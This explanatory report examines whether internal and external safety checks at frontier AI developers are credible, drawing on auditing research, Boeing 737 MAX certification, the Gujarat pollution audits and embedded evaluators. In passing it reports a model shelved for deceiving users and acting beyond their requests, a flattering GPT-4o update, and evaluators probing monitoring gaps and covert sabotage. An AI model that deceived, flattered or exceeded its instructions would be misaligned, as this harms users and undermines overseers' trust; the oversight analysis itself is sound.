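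Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, with AI tools to help both. The shortage is less serious for system and governance audits, where existing audit skills are useful, so a company could begin with those. It would probably need outside specialists or its own safety researchers to audit the models. Researchers who move into audit should wait before examining any safeguard they helped to design.

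The hardest objection to answer is that a company's leaders can control its auditors. Schuett warns that senior managers often influence auditors informally, and Gomez and colleagues describe the difficulty of staying independent in founder-led companies. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors and independent testers, and argues that regulation will eventually be necessary because companies may not adopt internal audit voluntarily. Gomez and colleagues would separate auditors from the product and safety teams, not tie their incentives to releases, and have them report to the board. Reporting to the board protects auditors from a chief executive who wants to suppress a finding, but much less so if the chief executive also controls the board.

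## Can internal checkpoints be independent enough to be credible?

A company's internal checkers can have skill, time and direct access to the board, and outsiders may still have no good reason to believe their results. A developer's announcement that a model has passed its safety review reads the same whether the review was strict or somebody buried a failure. We therefore need to ask separately whether an internal check finds problems and stops them, and whether anyone outside the company can tell that it does.

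An internal check can do the first job well. No company can do the second on its word alone, however honest its staff are, so outsiders need to examine at least some of the evidence themselves.

### How much a pass tells an outsider

Suppose 20% of the systems that reach an internal check are unsafe, and the check detects 90% of the unsafe ones and never fails a safe one. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe, and the check catches 180 of them. The other 20 pass along with the 800 safe ones, so a system that passes has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe (20 in 820), down from 20% before the check.

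Now suppose that the company suppresses half of the failures it detects. This can happen without anyone lying, as when an engineer reruns a test until the model passes or a manager decides that a failure doesn't matter. Another 90 unsafe systems then pass, so 110 of the 910 passing systems, or 12%, are unsafe. If the company suppresses every failure, all 1,000 systems pass and 20% of them are unsafe, the same share as before the check, so a pass gives outsiders no information.

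In general, let *u* be the share of systems that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the check detects, and *s* the share of detected failures that the company suppresses. The probability that a system is unsafe although it passed is:

*u*(1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) / (1 − *ud*(1 − *s*))

| Detected failures that the company suppresses | Unsafe systems among those that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
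| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| All | 20% |

An outsider usually doesn't know *s*. Suppose a hospital thinks a developer is equally likely to report every failure or suppress every one. Averaging over the two possibilities again gives a risk of 12%. Even if the developer is completely honest and its own staff rightly put the risk at 2.4%, the hospital has no grounds for going below 12%, so the result has little credibility even though the check works.

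Better tests do little to close this gap. If the company suppresses half of its failures, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% only lowers the risk after a pass from 12.1% to 11.2%. Cutting suppression from a half to a quarter, with detection still at 90%, lowers it to 7.5%.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who distrusts internal checks altogether can argue as follows:

1. People who work for a company share its interest in releasing the product.
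2. That interest bends their judgement, or what they report.
3. Outsiders cannot see when this has happened.
4. Safeguards inside the company cannot repair the damage.

If all four claims are true, an outsider should give an internal pass very little weight. But each claim is open to a serious objection.

### Whose interest a checker shares

A company that thinks ahead should want its checkers to be strict, because a dangerous product can cost it far more than a delay. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. By the end of 2019, Boeing had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage, and it then stopped production for several months.

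A company has good reasons to have its own people check an AI system, since they know it best. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, adds that internal methods were more mature than external ones, but warns that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

The company's long-term interest is weak protection, though, because a delay costs money immediately and an accident may never happen. Much of the harm from a frontier model might also fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

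A better objection to the first claim is that a checker's interests depend on the terms of the job. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a later system, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorised representatives", and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts.

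The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems. The engineer said that under the old system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone under the new one. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that the old system prevented more accidents. But Boeing paid its employees under both systems. The important change was in who appointed them and who could end the appointment. An AI company could also change who appoints and removes its own checkers.

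### Whether the interest bends judgement

Auditors have the same conflict as Boeing's representatives, because the company they audit pays them. Even honest auditors may be compromised because, according to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, professionals often don't realize how much such conflicts have affected them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Nine of them later withdrew their answers. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts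 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

The gap appeared even though the auditors were only imagining the client and had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned bias, and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

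Still, the effect was modest. The investor's auditors rejected 79% of the accounts and the company's auditors 71%, so changing the client turned about one in ten rejections into approvals. If this were the only distortion in an internal safety check, the risk after a pass in the earlier example would nearly double, from 2.4% to 4.5%, but a pass would still be strong evidence of safety. Real employees have colleagues and careers to think about, so the effect inside a company may be larger.

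The other two experiments each used 112 paid volunteers, who were not auditors. Groups of four played a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and negotiated the sale of a fictional company. The agents first advised their own side, then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned extra money if their estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. In the second experiment, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

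Paying the agents a fixed fee instead of a share of the outcome made no clear difference to these private estimates. In the third experiment, whether the agents had chatted with their clients or never met them made no clear difference either. Each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. But the results give little reason to think that a company can solve the problem just by removing release bonuses from its safety staff. The company would probably do better to keep anyone who has argued for the launch out of the review, since these agents became biased after taking a side.

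In 1997 Bazerman and two other researchers called it psychologically impossible for auditors to remain objective under existing arrangements. King (2000) disputed this in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*. In the experiment, 44 pairs of students played a game in which a "manager" chose how much money to steal and an "auditor" tried to predict the amount. Some managers could send reassuring messages and let the auditor see what they had done in the first five rounds. Their auditors trusted them more, and these managers then stole more.

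The extra trust disappeared when the auditors had first spent time together as a group and knew that the group would learn which of them had incurred the highest damages. King concluded that accounting firms should build close-knit audit teams. The evidence is weak because each condition had only eleven pairs of students, but it is the best available objection to the second claim. An AI company could apply King's conclusion by giving its checkers their own team, in which missing a fault is more embarrassing than delaying a launch. Group loyalty can also weaken the checks if checkers identify with the company instead.

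### What Boeing's checkers knew

Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in each crash that sensor gave false readings. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, authorised representatives at Boeing knew of several problems that they did not report to the FAA:

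- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later replied that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the same record limited the name to internal use.
- From 2015 to 2018 several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot called this condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, according to a summary from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).
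- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments.
- In 2017 a representative knew that an alert about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing went on delivering the aircraft.

Boeing's own tests and engineers had therefore found some of the most important weaknesses years before the first crash. Colleagues explained the concerns away, or nobody passed them on, and in the simulator case no rule specifically required anyone to tell the FAA. The Bayesian example describes this kind of suppression, and much of it at Boeing required no deliberate deceit.

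Pressure was also common. In an internal survey of Boeing's representatives in November 2016, 39% of the more than 520 respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the survey came up at a congressional hearing in 2019, Boeing's chief executive emphasised that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but understanding the process is of limited use to employees who are afraid to use it.

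The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. But a team of aviation authorities commissioned by the FAA reached similar conclusions about delegation. The team also found that the FAA had at first kept the MCAS-related safety documents for its own review but later handed them over to Boeing. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, about one for every 60 representatives. The case therefore counts against weak outside oversight as well as internal checks. If the rules did allow all of this, Boeing's checkers could comply with them and still leave the regulator uninformed.

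### What outsiders can see of AI companies

The FAA had legal authority over Boeing and an office dedicated to the company, but it did not have complete information about MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. Outsiders usually know much less about an AI company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but nothing in the public record contradicts it.

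Outsiders can, however, learn something from decisions that cost a company money. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond users' requests without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's own researchers had found the problems in internal tests. The company gave up a good deal by acting on these findings, since people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

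This is strong evidence that an internal check at a frontier developer can stop a release, but it doesn't establish how much more an outsider should trust later passes. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company reports every failure it detects and that it reports only half of them. On the earlier figures, the company would announce a failure for 18% of its systems in the first case and 9% in the second. One announced failure therefore doubles the odds that the company reports everything, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. The risk the outsider should attach to the company's next pass falls from 7.5% to 5.9%.

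The details of the case also support a small change. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. The statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify where the bar was. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so safety and commercial interests favored the same decision. A harder test for an internal check would be a model that customers love but that endangers other people.

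The record also contains cases of hurried or overruled testing:

- In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week before a launch in May. It had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.
- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, where it had once allowed months. OpenAI defended its balance between speed and thoroughness, and better automated tests may justify part of the reduction.
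- Later that month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. By the company's own account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its measurements and the reactions of trial users looked good, and it later called this the wrong decision.

In the last case the overruled testers were right, and a rule that gave their doubts more weight would have prevented the release. It is less clear whether the shorter tests missed anything serious. The public learned about the shorter tests because employees and testers talked to journalists, and about the flattery because users could see it.

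Companies also sometimes disclose their own failures voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, published its finding that it had completed some evaluations late and without basic elicitation. But neither the good cases nor the bad ones allow anyone to estimate how often companies suppress failures, because outsiders can't count the failures that stayed secret. The third claim is therefore mostly right. Outsiders can see occasional signs of whether a check works, but not enough to measure how well it works.

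### Reporting to the board

A direct line to the board is of little use if the directors don't act, as Boeing's experience shows. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, warned his superiors in 2018 about exhausted workers and quality problems, and recommended temporarily halting production. On 19 February 2019, after the first crash, he wrote to every member of the board. He later said that none of them replied. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after the letter.

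There is no evidence that the production problems contributed to either crash. Pierson had also retired by then, and directors would have found it harder to ignore a head of audit with a regular place on their agenda. Reporting to the board is worth having for that reason, but it mainly helps the company stop its own mistakes. Outsiders gain very little from it if they can't see what the checker told the board or how the board responded.

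### Thresholds fixed in advance

Bias can influence a judgment more when the case is unclear, as all five of the auditors' cases were. A threshold set before the test leaves less to argue about afterwards. If the threshold is public and dated, outsiders can also see whether the company changed it.

A threshold has no effect unless missing it automatically triggers a consequence. Boeing's engineers had a published assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds and a test result of more than ten, yet certification of the 737 MAX went ahead. A company should therefore write down what happens when a model misses a threshold, who must be told and how soon.

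Stricter rules won't remove all bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web. In an AI evaluation, someone still has to decide whether a failed run counts as the model's inability or a broken tool, and those decisions can bring a score below a threshold without anyone changing the threshold.

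Regulators also find it difficult to set criteria early. After quality problems at Boeing, the US transport department's inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria that Boeing had to meet before regaining delegated powers. The FAA agreed to do this by 30 September 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. That same month, it gave Boeing back part of its power to certify new aircraft. If the FAA set the criteria no earlier than promised, it had little time to measure Boeing's progress against them.

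### Publishing all results

A company that must publish every result can't suppress unfavorable ones. The main objection is that it might look less hard for problems. NTIA accepts that outside scrutiny could discourage rigorous self-examination, and cites a software industry association's warning that compulsory disclosure would make internal assessments less thorough. The association's members have an interest in saying this because they would have to disclose their own results, but the concern is reasonable.

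The Bayesian example gives a way to weigh the benefit of publication against its harm. Suppose publication ends all suppression but makes the company test so timidly that it detects only 60% of unsafe systems instead of 90%. The risk after a pass is then 9.1%. For a company that used to suppress half of its failures, this is an improvement on 12%, and publication would raise the risk only if detection fell below 45%. For a company that was already reporting everything, the same change would raise the risk from 2.4% to 9.1%.

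A company can avoid much of this drawback by publishing the number and type of all its tests, with a pass or fail for each, and sharing sensitive details only with an assessor who has a duty of confidentiality. Outsiders then need some assurance that the list is complete. The company could register each test before running it, so that outsiders could see if a result was missing.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is no substitute for disclosing results. In the 2002 article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors who learn of an auditor's conflict can't work out how far to discount the auditor's opinion, and that disclosure might make the auditor more biased. A note in a system card that the developer ran its own tests has the same weakness, because readers learn that they should discount the result but not by how much.

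### Protected dissent

Staff often know about a suppressed failure long before anyone else does. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* explains that the agency issued a policy in September 2022 to protect manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf from interference by their employers. The FAA found that between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside this delegation programme still pressed a representative within it to sign off a 737 MAX. This was one reason for a $3.1 million fine in 2025, ArcaMax reports.

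The policy evidently did not end the pressure, but this time the FAA found out and acted. An internal hotline would not have been enough for that. In the MCAS cases, colleagues on the same project heard a representative's concern and explained it away. A channel for dissent at an AI company should therefore reach someone outside the project and, for serious risks, someone outside the company.

Such a channel also lets outsiders learn more from silence. If staff can safely report a hidden failure to a regulator and nobody does, outsiders have some reason to believe there was none. They can infer very little from silence at a company where people fear for their jobs, as three dismissed OpenAI safety employees claimed their former colleagues did.

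### Outside spot checks

All the remedies so far depend on someone inside the company applying them properly, and outsiders have to trust that person. A spot check by someone the company didn't choose reduces this dependence, even if it covers only a small part of the work.

In something close to an experiment, the FAA and Boeing began in September 2025 to issue airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks. The results were comparable, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. In July 2026, after eight months of data, the FAA allowed Boeing to issue certificates for all new aircraft of both types. The agency announced at the same time that its oversight would continue (FAA, 2026).

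Outsiders need this kind of comparison between an internal and an outside checker on similar work, and AI companies could copy the method. But Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results. Confirming that each finished aircraft was fit to fly was also a fairly routine task. The failures over MCAS concerned the safety of the design itself, on which two competent checkers may disagree, so agreement on the production line is weak evidence about judgements of design safety.

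A small number of spot checks can be enough. In the earlier example, a company that suppresses half of its detected failures has 910 passes, of which 90, or about 10%, are suppressed failures. If an outsider picks passes at random and repeats the test properly, 10 repeats give a 65% chance of exposing at least one suppressed failure, and 30 give a 96% chance. A frontier developer may release only three or four major models a year, which is too few to sample, so the outsider should sample individual test runs and compare the raw logs with what the company reported. If the company hid one run in ten, checking 30 randomly chosen runs would probably expose it.

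Spot checks fail when they come too late or look at the wrong things. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. The inspector general had already found that the FAA's oversight often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. For a frontier model, the sample should come from the riskiest tests, and the outsider should finish before the release, or before internal use if the danger starts then.

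There is evidence that outside checks can find problems that insiders miss or leave alone, as METR did when it tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in 2026. There is also evidence that the prospect of a recheck makes the first checker more honest, as it did for environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The fourth claim in the sceptical argument is therefore right about the credibility of safeguards that stay entirely inside a company. With an outside spot check, internal staff can still do most of the work, and outsiders can have reason to believe them.

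That only holds if the outside assessor is free to choose the sample and publish the result. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. A company that picks which logs the assessor sees, or that can veto the report, can still suppress findings at a later stage.

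## What do outside assessors add, and how independent are they?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the survey's size and coarse answer options, and pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

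METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared by then, including its own tests of the model. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. The review was useful even though it didn't change the conclusion, because a developer might one day rely on an equally weak survey to clear a more dangerous model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's August report on a point that matters more in practice. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that models from July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October 2026, METR also reported that its staff, who had deep access, had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

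### Who the assessors are

| Assessor | What it usually sees | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Unreleased models and some internal documents, by invitation | Donors or the developer | They need another invitation next time |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | Unreleased models, usually by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | Politicians may put pressure on them |
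| Audit and consulting firms, such as Accenture | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer | They may earn money from AI in other ways |
| Unpaid researchers | The public product, after release | Universities, donors or nobody | They can't look behind the public filters |

None of these assessors normally has stop authority. They can report a problem, but the developer decides whether to hold the release.

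Government institutes don't depend on a developer's money, but they depend on a government. The US institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A company's political friends or enemies could therefore affect its evaluation, although the request doesn't show that anyone has changed a result.

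Researchers not paid by the developer have the most freedom to publish but the least information to work with. The University of Michigan team that tested Epic's sepsis model could check the vendor's claim directly because it had its own patients' records. Researchers outside a frontier developer rarely have comparable data. They test a model after customers have started using it, with its public filters in place and usually a cap on the number of requests.

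### The four AI Assurance Levels

"An independent party reviewed the model" could mean that the party spent a week sending prompts or six months reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers the difference.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Similar to the best outside assessments today | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties |
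| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, including about the organisation | How well the company as a whole manages its risks |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, though major deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a major deception | Enough to detect such a deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

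Suppose a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with cyberattacks. An AAL-1 auditor might try to get past the filters in the version the developer supplies, and trust that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the change log and interview engineers, and so learn that somebody loosened a filter in June. An AAL-3 auditor could compare the log with the developer's deployment systems. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the developer isn't also running an undisclosed, unfiltered model.

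Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So for now, no outside audit can rule out determined deception by the company being audited.

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the company's safety. A bad result from an AAL-2 audit is therefore more credible than one from an AAL-1 audit.

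Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true, which could happen within days for a frontier model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one use of a model shouldn't carry over to another. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with a model can't rely on a review of how the same model drafts emails.

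### Access, time and the right to publish

The assessor's access largely determines how much a clean result is worth. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. They combine the first two into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, which may be enough for a minor update.
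- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This suits a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all the internals and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for very large jumps in capability, or where the release depends on the result.

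Extra access helps outside evaluators find problems. Suppose a model gives a dangerous short answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to sample it. If the company also shares its own test results and describes its safeguards, the evaluator can look for what the company missed instead of repeating its work.

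Outside assessors often get less time than they should. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. Suppose a safeguard has a serious hole and testers have a 10% chance of finding it on any given day. They have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it in five days and a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing it in 20 days, but in either case a team that missed it could truthfully report that it found nothing.

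Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it outputs, and evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and escorted visits, can probably manage these risks. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often seek outside assessments voluntarily. That argument is weaker, because a company might volunteer for a week of black-box testing and still not think white-box access is worth the risk.

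Even a thorough assessment is of little use to the public if the developer can block its publication. Suppose an assessor carries out ten reviews and finds serious problems in three. If developers can veto publication, the public may see only the seven favourable reports. If they can only remove confidential details, the public sees all ten, though the three unfavourable ones may have many gaps.

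Readers need to judge the assessor as well as the verdict, so publishing the verdict alone isn't enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks that the science of AI risk is too immature for auditors to verify companies' claims neatly, and that investigators should therefore focus on producing new evidence.

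### When the audited company chooses the auditor

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain industrial plants to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

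They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, the plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers changed the arrangement in several ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements, known as back-checks.
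- In the second year, they tied part of the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report. If the seven reported violators did exceed the limit, 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports (56%) did too. A clean report lowered the probability of a violation only from 59% to 56%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from it.

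Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If the improvement was the same for particulates, a plant with a clean report would have had a 20% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 56%. Pollution from the plants they audited also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

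Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants that hadn't chosen them. So the difference came largely from the terms of the work rather than the character of the firms. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### Who chooses and pays AI assessors

AI developers have much the same power as the Gujarat plants. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

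The comparison is imperfect. METR has publicly called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a Gujarat auditor who wanted to be hired again would have been unlikely to do. But few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model, so a developer has little choice of assessor. That could change as more firms enter the market, some of which may compete by being easy to work with.

An evaluator can also depend on a company's money without being paid for evaluations. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Losing the goodwill of one company's staff would hurt an evaluator with this budget, although donors who work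 on AI may well want strict evaluation.

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists several gaps in the standard. For example, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer from it. The standard also can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. The missing employment checks would be easy to add, but the fear of losing access is harder to remove, because disclosure doesn't help as long as the developer chooses which evaluators get access again.

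Critics also point to personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. People who rely on an evaluation need to know about both kinds of tie, because friendships could make the evaluator lenient and closeness to a movement worried about catastrophe might make it too ready to see danger.

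The Gujarat reforms suggest a way to reduce the developer's control, although each is harder to apply to AI.

| In Gujarat | For AI developers | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the assessor from an approved list | Few assessors have the skills, and the developer must trust them with its secrets |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a common fund, or the government pays | A few large companies would supply most of the fund, or politicians would control it |
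| Back-checks | Another team repeats a random sample of the tests | The team needs the same version of the model, and some findings rest on judgement |
| Pay for accuracy | Assessors earn more when repeat tests confirm their results | It only works for tests with a clear answer |

Back-checks seem like the best place to start, because developers could still choose their assessors and a company could agree to the checks in an ordinary contract. Random assignment would make assessors more independent, but it probably requires more assessors than there are now.

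Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate who pays from who evaluates. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. New state laws on licences and audits may help create such a system, though not all of them change who pays.

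### Assessors embedded in the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators are hard to classify as internal or external, because other organisations employ them but they work in the developer's offices and talk to its staff every day.

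Despite the name, they are closer to IEEE's integrated arrangement than to its embedded one if they control their own work and someone outside the development organisation controls their budget.

Accenture doesn't meet the condition about money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a team, led by Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty, that tests models and safeguards and assesses alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and those clients are less likely to buy if they think AI is unsafe. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

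METR's team is much smaller. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what evaluators understand. Six people can't follow everything that happens at a frontier developer, so the value of their work depends a lot on whether they can choose what to examine.

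OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, since each team gets only what its assessment needs. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR may set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Such narrow assignments can produce thorough work, but the developer still controls the subject, and problems outside it may go unexamined.

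The companies and the evaluators have also argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, which might prevent leaks but would also make staff less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem.

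Two days later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove confidential information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

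That may be true, and faster competitors could themselves be a danger. METR also had the right to disclose the cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that the evidence is incomplete, which is much better than if the cuts were undisclosed. But they have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most, and can't assess the evidence for themselves as Cotra recommends.

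Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. One further limit is that Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records the conversation. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but the public won't learn what the engineer said.

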